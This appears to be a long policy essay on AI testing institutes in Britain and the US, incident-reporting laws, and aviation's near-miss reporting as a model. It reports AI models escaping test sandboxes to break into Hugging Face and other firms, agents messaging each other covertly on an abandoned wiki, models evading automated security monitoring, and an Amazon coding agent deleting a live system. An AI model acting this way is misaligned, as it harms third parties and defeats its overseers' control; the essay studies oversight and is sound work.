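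Since then both governments have narrowed their institutes' mandates. The American institute has also had a small budget, directors who stayed only briefly, and limits on what it may publish. These problems do different kinds of damage. Suppose a new model ranks job applicants with foreign-sounding names below others. An institute whose mandate leaves out bias will not run the test that would reveal this. Suppose the model also obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a long email, and finding this flaw takes two specialists a month. If one of them has left, the developer may release the model before the other finishes. If both find the flaw but may not publish it, they can still warn the developer, but not a hospital that already uses the model.

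### From safety to security in Britain

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the British institute, wanted it to explore every kind of risk, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme dangers, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the next government, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI).

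Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. The institute would study how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. Kyle also wanted the government to consider whether models might become dangerous without anyone misusing them. But the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

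Kyle argued that his department already dealt with those issues elsewhere and that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous eighteen months. He added in a statement to Parliament the same day, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), that the new name reflected priorities the staff had "always focussed on".

That last claim is only partly true. Security and crime were in the mandate from the start, but so were AI's wider effects on society, and the institute's early work in 2024 included tests for bias. Kyle treated what he saw as the institute's main work as its only work. Lee describes the same thing in agencies whose core mission replaces their broader legal duties.

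Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, told The Independent that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it had promised to tackle through its AI testing institute. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, welcomed signs that AISI might investigate the risks of military AI. But she warned that superficial checks in the name of security could clear models before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators to be independent of partnerships with industry. Kyle had told Parliament that the institute's work was based on such partnerships. Because it had no legal power to demand models, it would have trouble testing unreleased ones without them.

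### Who took over the work on bias?

Kyle named two programs that would deal with bias. The government launched the first, a grant competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge, in October 2023, with up to £400,000 for teams developing ways to reduce bias in AI. The other promotes "AI assurance", the checks and certificates companies can use to show that an AI system works as it should. Both may make some products fairer, but neither gives officials the job of examining leading models for bias before release. The grant competition was also already running when AISI still had bias in its mandate.

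Britain's equality and data-protection regulators can also act against biased AI, as they could before 2025, but they usually encounter a biased system only after an employer or a bank has started using it. AISI's staff can test models before release. They could give a model ten thousand pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and compare the scores within a day.

This resembles the Federal Reserve's decision to send complaints about mortgage lenders to an agency that did not examine lenders. The loss is smaller here because anyone can run the test with job applications once a model is on sale, and university researchers often do, whereas outsiders could not see a lender's files. AISI could have run the test sooner and taken the result straight to the developer. Birtwistle's doubt still seems justified, because the government left this work to whoever chose to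 do it.

### What the narrower institute still finds

AISI's record on security supports the case for focus. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's documentation for its GPT-5.6 model and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. Neither company lists any that the American institute found.

The two institutes also work together. In July 2026 they assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, within a week of its release. In one test, the model had to attack a simulated company network of about twenty computers (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly twenty hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it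 from trying. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack.

Even within security, specialists can miss a danger because they are testing for another one. In August, security researchers reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a testing environment and reached the open internet, as Khanna (2026) recounts in a letter to the US Commerce Secretary. The institutes had measured how well the model could attack when told to, but their preliminary assessment did not address whether it would break out of a test on its own.

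AISI's findings on subjects outside Kyle's list are more telling. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a study from AISI and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In December 2025, AISI published a survey in which about a third of British adults said they had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. It also described users of AI companions who reported something like withdrawal when the service went down.

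Persuasion is clearly relevant to security because a hostile government could use it. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is much less relevant, yet AISI's researchers were able to study that too. A minister's statement about focus apparently leaves staff more freedom than a law that excludes a subject, such as the one that kept the CFTC away from private derivatives. But neither piece of research concerned bias, so this work is poor evidence that AISI would notice a model marking down applicants because of their names.

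### The American institute becomes CAISI

The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Under President Biden it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart tested new models from both companies and published the results.

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI soon after returning to office. A month later, AI safety advocates criticized the administration over reports that it was targeting NIST (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*). In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had removed the terms "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to the AI Safety Institute's research partners and had asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological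 bias".

That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) describe CAISI's job as testing and research for "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems". AISI's mandate had moved in the same direction four months before CAISI's.

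The administration also gave CAISI a new subject. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the institute to study Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish evaluations where appropriate. CAISI covered it in its evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek that September, but by the following summer it had disappeared from the institute's reports. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, covers a Chinese model's general ability, hacking skill, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, but has no section on censorship.

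Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick whether CAISI would test for propaganda in future. Readers of the reports can't tell whether CAISI still runs these tests. It may have stopped, in which case it will not notice if Chinese models become more manipulative, or it may be keeping the results inside the government.

### A small budget and short-lived directors

News reports give different figures for the American institute's budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts it at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million and AISI's at almost six times as much. The difference is a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which CAISI is spreading over two years:

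**funds for the year = yearly appropriation + half the loan = $10 million + $5 million = $15 million**

The two comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million (eight times $10 million) or $90 million (six times $15 million). AISI has put its own funding at £66 million a year, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. The lower American figure, $10 million, is a better guide to what the American institute can afford in the long run, because the loan will run out.

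| | Britain's AISI | The American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Main subjects | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime, models that act dangerously on their own | Weapons, cyberattacks, Chinese models |
| Yearly funds | $80–90 million | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan |
| Staff | More than three times as many as the American institute in mid-2026 | Less than a third of AISI's |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
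| Recent publications | Tests of models, research on society | Tests of Chinese models, technical guidance |
| Leadership | Interim director appointed in September 2025 | Acting director since July 2026 |

*Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in the free-market Manhattan Institute's magazine City Journal, argues that CAISI "has the right focus but needs more capacity". CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 suggests that its staff are good at their jobs. The model's developer, Z.ai, placed the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on programming problems that CAISI had written and kept private so that the model could not have seen them in training. CAISI also found that the model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but never refused any of ten tasks in which it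 had to build a working attack step by step and the malicious purpose was less obvious.

A single report of this kind required the staff to run the model on their own servers, test its abilities on nine sets of problems, and try dozens of known tricks for getting past its safeguards. CAISI, the American institute, has less than a third of AISI's staff, so it has to leave more models and dangers untested. More money would help it notice flaws, but only in the subjects its present mandate allows it to study, which do not include bias in hiring.

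The institute has also had trouble keeping directors. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. Transformer reported that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, while Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced him out too. Arvind Raman, NIST's director, has been acting head since, and the institute still had no permanent director in November.

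This turnover may have harmed CAISI's testing less than its influence on decisions. Transformer's sources said that CAISI continued testing as before, and its staff include Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models follow human intentions. But in 2026, the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and CAISI seems to have tested the technology only days earlier and to have had little influence on the decision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House staff and business leaders had much more influence.

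The British institute has also had an interim director, who was previously chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also an adviser to the prime minister on AI. An institute can therefore still have influence under a temporary director.

### What stopped in June 2026

The American institute had been gaining access to more models. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month the department removed the details from its website without explanation.

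On June 2, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It called for a voluntary arrangement in which companies would let the government examine new models up to thirty days before wider release. According to Budd (2026), a letter from a Republican senator, the order also told the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability.

A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story. CAISI could still evaluate models internally and work with other agencies. At the time, officials were growing more concerned that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons.

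NIST lists several publications from the institute since June, including the assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.3, advice on handling incidents during AI training, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out difficult tasks. The Associated Press therefore overstated the change when it wrote in November that the institute "has stopped publishing its research". The pause seems to have applied mainly to evaluations of American models.

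CAISI had not published many of those anyway. In its first year under that name, its full public evaluations were mostly of Chinese models, such as Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. In September 2025 it did describe flaws its staff had found in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer. The assessments it published after the pause also include some results from American models for comparison. In the GLM-5.2 report, for example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% on a test of building attacks on browser software, and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. CAISI ran the American models with some of their safeguards turned off, which an ordinary customer could not have done.

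The public can still learn how capable some American models are, but is less likely to learn what CAISI found when it examined a new model before release.

Institutes have good reasons to keep some findings secret. A detailed account of how to get around a model's safeguards would help attackers until the developer fixed the problem. But an institute can publish a model's scores without explaining how to misuse it, as UK AISI did in July for the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Legislators from both parties wanted CAISI to make more of its work public. Budd asked the White House to let it publish as much as possible, arguing that its findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Khanna wanted to know why officials had blocked the reports.

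CAISI's staff can still notice flaws during the pause. If they tell the developer and the right officials, a flaw may get fixed without the public ever hearing of it. But secrecy could make the staff worse at noticing flaws over time, because outsiders cannot correct mistakes in tests they have not seen. Suppose CAISI tests a model's safeguards only in English and concludes that they are sound. A researcher in Brazil who read the report could point out that the model answers the same dangerous questions in Portuguese. If CAISI does not publish the report, it may make the same mistake with the next model.

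Secrecy also makes the institute's performance harder to judge. The missing American entries in OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation could mean that CAISI found no serious flaws, or that it found some and the companies did not publish them. The OCC created the same uncertainty before the mortgage crisis by correcting banks privately.

### Closer to the White House

In autumn 2026 the institute changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that Trump had ordered the whole executive branch to adopt his term for AI. Unlike the 2025 change, this one mainly concerned vocabulary.

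A change in who supervises the staff may matter more. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the institute. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI.

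In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that the administration might change or play down findings to please the AI industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

The argument for more influence has some support, because the institute had little say over Mythos and Fable while it reported only to the Commerce Department. An official who works near the decision-makers could at least bring them a test result before they acted. But Cairncross was one of the officials who told the institute to pause its public reports, and the institute's staff have seen the White House remove a director after four days. They may hesitate to report that a model from a favored company is dangerous, or avoid running a test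 that could produce an unwelcome answer. If they avoid the test, political pressure will have kept the government, as well as the public, from learning of the danger.

Outsiders could look for such pressure by comparing what the British and American institutes find in the same models. If CAISI repeatedly missed serious flaws that AISI had found, its smaller staff might be the reason. But if it missed them mainly in models from companies close to the administration, understaffing would be a poor explanation. Outsiders could have begun this comparison in 2024, when the institutes published joint tests of American models. To make it now, they would need CAISI to publish its findings on American models again.

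## Who learns of harm done by AI systems, and who investigates it?

AI testing institutes can find flaws in a model, but they usually have no way to learn that it has harmed someone. Officials learn of such harm from incident reports, complaints or the press. Most laws requiring incident reports are new. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted them for general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of tasks), according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

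### Where a report can go

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office. According to DLA Piper (2025), an incident is serious if it leads, even indirectly, to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The law firm adds that many of these terms are vague.

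Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also accepted fixed deadlines for reporting incidents. These include five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights or property, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the signatories. Meta did not sign the code.

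Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, have a separate duty to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). But EU lawmakers have postponed the main requirements for these systems, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), so national authorities will probably receive few such reports for some time.

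California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models fifteen days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The office does not publish the reports, though it must produce anonymized yearly summaries from 2027. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law more closely, allows only 72 hours and is due to take effect in January 2027. Federal preemption threatens both laws. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot itself repeal them.

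Anyone can complain to the FTC about a business. Wired reported in October 2025 that the FTC had received 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT between January 2023 and August 2025. Most were about ordinary matters such as cancelling a subscription, but a few described delusions that the chatbot had allegedly encouraged. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT by then, so 200 complaints are almost useless for estimating how common such harm is.

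Researchers also keep public databases. The AI Incident Database relies largely on news reports. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to summarize and classify news stories. The monitor has two entries for a July break-in by OpenAI's models, so a count of its entries would include that break-in twice. The first is OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). The second, OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), dates from August, after a US state began investigating.

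| Channel | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Who can investigate | Known reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most powerful models | Developers, to the AI Office | Without undue delay; fixed deadlines under the code | The AI Office | At least two disclosures, both by OpenAI |
| EU, high-risk systems | Providers, to national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest cases | National authorities | None known; main requirements postponed |
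| California | Developers or the public, to the emergency office | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The attorney general | None published |
| New York | Developers, to a state office | 72 hours | The attorney general | Not yet in force |
| FTC | Anyone | None | The FTC | 200 mentioning ChatGPT by August 2025 |
| Public databases | Anyone, but mostly journalists | None | Nobody | About 1,600 cases in the AI Incident Database |

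### Who noticed the break-ins?

In 2026 several AI models taking cybersecurity tests entered the systems of real companies that had nothing to do with the tests. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. It detected and stopped the intrusion itself, then announced on July 16 that an AI agent had been responsible. The agent belonged to OpenAI, whose *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the start of the intrusion to about July 11. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to discover what their models had been doing, and the next day they connected it to Hugging Face. They told Hugging Face and announced it publicly on July 21.

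OpenAI could have learned of the problem much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw models reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not understand what the team had found. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Structural secrecy kept these warnings apart, as it had at NASA and the SEC.

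OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests, a review described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review began on July 23, and by the next day staff had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. A setup error had left the models connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation. Anthropic notified the affected organizations on July 27. The two it could reach had not noticed anything.

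In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Its automated search had missed a set of records, which staff came across in August while preparing files for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search from about 141,000 records to 481 million and found no more cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, which AISI, the British testing institute, reported on August 4. During one of AISI's own tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

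OpenAI's agents used an abandoned German-language wiki, which was not part of any company's systems, to pass messages to one another for two months. Outside researchers found the roughly 18,000 posts they left.

| Case | Who noticed first | How long it took | Whom the developer told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | Days; OpenAI made the connection after about nine | Hugging Face, law enforcement, the EU's AI Office, the public |
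| Anthropic models at three organizations, from April | Anthropic | Up to about three months | The testing partner, the organizations, the public |
| Anthropic model at a fourth organization, January | Anthropic | About seven months | The organization, the public |
| Anthropic model in AISI's test | AISI | Not public | AISI already knew |
| OpenAI agents on the German wiki, spring | Outside researchers | Months | The European Commission, the public |

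No regulator noticed any of these cases first. AISI did notice one, but only because it was running the test. In most of the others, the developer had the evidence in its files and had not looked for it. Anthropic's figures give some idea of how hard it would have been to find by chance. The first three incidents involved six test runs:

**runs that entered real systems ÷ runs reviewed = 6 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 1 in 23,500**

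An inspector who read 1,000 of these records at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding even one of the six. Staff who knew what to look for found all three incidents within two days. Companies that look harder report more, as with crash reports from automated cars, so a lack of reports from other developers is weak evidence about their safety. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that nobody in government knows how often developers have kept such cases to themselves.

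### Did California's law require a report?

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as bodily injury. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, consider whether the fourth could cover the Hugging Face break-in. The fourth kind applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and reveal a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's law and a new one in Illinois use the same definition.

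Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. In July it was unclear whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The damage was also far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than fifty people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. According to KQED, the law also expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That seems to overstate the exclusion, which covers tests meant to provoke deception, while OpenAI was testing hacking skill. Anthropic's incidents fit the law's definition even less well, because its models reached the internet through an open connection.

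The conditions also require a developer to know a good deal about an incident before it has to report it. If the law had applied, OpenAI's fifteen days would have run out on August 4. Important evidence of deception came three weeks after that deadline, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their investigation on August 26. They found that the models had evaded automated security checks but made less effort to avoid people, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

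California would not have learned much from a compulsory report anyway, since the law requires little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena want companies to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or weak security, even if nobody was hurt, and they want officials to have the power to investigate. The investigators from METR and Redwood had no such power. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that three people worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, which they could do only because OpenAI let them in.

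The main argument against stricter rules is that they may make companies less open. In UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), Tim Laseter warns that regulations that discourage voluntary reports could leave both government and industry less informed. The events of July partly support him, since OpenAI's voluntary announcement led directly to Anthropic's search. But a voluntary system also exposes companies that report incidents to more scrutiny than those that don't. Arnold and Llerena suggest reducing the reporting burden by letting companies combine and anonymize some reports and giving them more time for incidents that are not urgent.

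### Does the EU's research exemption cover these tests?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development done before a model goes on the market. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used solely for such work. According to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that the company never intended to release.

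*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) therefore concludes that the break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI did have to report it, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues more generally that the Act may cover models a company uses only internally.

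There are several arguments for applying the Act. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide by the law firm Weil, explains that a purely internal model is out of scope only if it is not essential to a product or service and does not affect individuals' rights. A model that obtains private data from another company might fail the second condition. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The argument from that phrase is weaker than it seems, because the Act uses it for deliberate trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had meant to keep its models isolated.

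A better argument is based on the models OpenAI and Anthropic do sell. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks from a powerful model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The Commission could ask whether a company that repeatedly failed to contain its test models had assessed those risks properly. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), people familiar with the matter have suggested a similar approach. But legal experts doubt this approach can overcome the exemption, since the incidents happened during testing.

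The exemption has a sensible purpose, to let researchers experiment without first satisfying a regulator. When a failed experiment harms nobody outside the laboratory, officials have little reason to ask about it. But the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* includes loss of control and cyberattacks among the dangers that developers must address, and these may first appear during tests. If the exemption covers the tests, the AI Office may have no right to demand that OpenAI explain how it isolates its models. In Britain, officials similarly read the 1931 asbestos rules so narrowly that the men who insulated boilers were outside the inspectors' reach.

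### What the Commission has asked

Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both companies on July 31. Two days later, the Commission gained the power to demand information, examine models and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Until then, the AI Office had relied mainly on informal discussions, and it planned to use its formal powers where discussions were not enough, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*.

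By early September the Commission had sent formal requests to several developers, which it did not name. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes these as the first reported use of the new powers. In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Among other things, the Commission has asked developers whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of, and whether the break-ins affected any organization based in the EU.

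A company can be fined just for giving misleading answers to a formal request, the lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web. A formal request is therefore much more useful than a conversation, provided the Commission has the right to make one.

On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January, according to Stanciuc. Officially, the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. If it opens the investigations, a court may eventually have to decide how far the exemption extends.

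OpenAI has also filed an incident report about the German wiki. The Commission would not tell reporters when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay", as the standard requires. It is also unclear which duty OpenAI was fulfilling, since nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. The report may still be useful when officials compare it with others. In November the AI Office presented an overview of incidents to an advisory group, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

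### How the FTC could open an inquiry

The FTC could start investigating AI without an AI law because Congress has banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce since 1938, without listing them. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The FTC can demand documents and testimony to investigate possible violations, even if nobody has complained. It had already used the ban on unfair practices against companies with poor cybersecurity.

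In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began over the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Consumer complaints alone would be unlikely to have led the FTC to the break-ins, because no customer could see the tests. The FTC's broad mandate still lets it ask about the break-ins, while the EU's much more detailed law may not let regulators do so.

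The FTC will still have to show that the conduct it learns about was deceptive or unfair to consumers. If a company had told customers that its test models could not reach the internet, the statement might have been deceptive, but a company that promised nothing would be harder to accuse of deception. Unfairness may also be hard to prove, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's models broke into businesses, and a consumer whose data they saw may not have lost anything. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this law, and must instead obtain an order against the company and then show that the company disobeyed it.

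Anthropic has said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. This is plausible because FTC orders often last twenty years. Companies may also conclude that disclosing an incident makes a subpoena more likely. The European Commission has tried to reduce this fear by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. US state officials are also investigating. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents.

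The FTC's inquiry also depends on its leaders' priorities. The agency's chairman jointly heads the president's AI task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), so he is investigating companies whose voluntary cooperation the administration also wants. His dual role may give him better information, but it could also make him reluctant to bring a case against those companies.

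### Harms that never become incidents

The compulsory channels all begin with an event that someone can date and describe, but some harms don't involve one. Suppose an AI assistant tends to recommend slightly overpriced loans, and 10 million people each overpay by $150. Their total loss of $1.5 billion exceeds California's $1 billion threshold, but that threshold applies to damage from a single incident. Under EU law, a $150 loss is unlikely to count as serious harm. A borrower who has never seen the cheaper loan has no reason to complain to the FTC, and a journalist with one borrower's story would have little to report. The developer could find the problem by comparing the recommendations with other loans on the market, but none of the incident-reporting laws requires it to look.

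Even an obvious failure may not have to be reported. In December 2025, an AI coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, assigned a routine bug fix, deleted and rebuilt a live system. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports that this caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed an employee's mistake in setting the agent's permissions. Whatever the cause, California's SB 53 would not have required a report, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below the law's threshold.

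Bollinger and colleagues also describe a slower harm: once AI agents prove useful, the people supervising them check their work less carefully and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. This may not become an incident on any particular day, so an investigator would have to study how the supervisors' behavior changed over months, perhaps by counting how often they rejected the agent's suggestions. Surveys can help with other gradual harms, as AISI's did when it asked British adults about using AI for emotional support.

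Researchers can also look for harms that nobody has formally reported. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has collected hundreds of cases of worrying AI behavior from conversations that users shared publicly. This method doesn't require a company's permission or a legal definition of an incident. But users share conversations that strike them as strange, and people who don't realize a chatbot has misled them have no reason to share theirs.

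## What keeps an oversight body able to notice new harms?

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles Airport flew into a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

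### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In 1975, the FAA started a program for reporting near misses, but pilots are reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licenses. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA recognized this and brought in NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, with FAA funding.

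The FAA also rewards people for reporting. A pilot who breaks a rule can avoid a fine or suspension by sending NASA a report within ten days. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists the conditions: the violation must be inadvertent, it must not involve a crime or an accident, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

Two analysts read each report within five working days. The staff are mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They group reports of the same event, code the important ones under standard categories, and sometimes phone the reporter for details. They then remove everything that could identify the reporter and destroy the original report. If a report describes a hazard, NASA sends an alert to somebody who can fix it. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could misread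 in bad weather. ASRS therefore helps at several points in the case pipeline by encouraging people to report, coding their reports and passing on warnings.

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000. NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts from more than 2.3 million reports:

**reports per alert = 2,300,000 ÷ 8,150 ≈ 282**

Researchers use the other reports to study problems such as fatigue. The reports also contributed to the 1981 rule that bans unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical moments. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented, so the best evidence that it works is a long list of corrections like the one in Los Angeles.

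NASA does not verify ASRS reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, and it cannot order anyone to correct a hazard. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not show how often something happens. The system also needs enough analysts. In an older InvestigateWest article, the director of ASRS said that the number of reports was breaking records while funding had been flat since 1997.

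ASRS would be hard to copy for AI. The FAA can offer pilots immunity because it has penalties to waive, while most AI engineers have more to fear from their employer than from a regulator. Removing names also protects a pilot better than it would protect an engineer. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft into the same airports, but perhaps twenty people would know if a particular model got out of its test environment. An AI version would probably have to publish less detail, and the law would have to protect people who file reports from being fired.

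### Investigators outside the regulator

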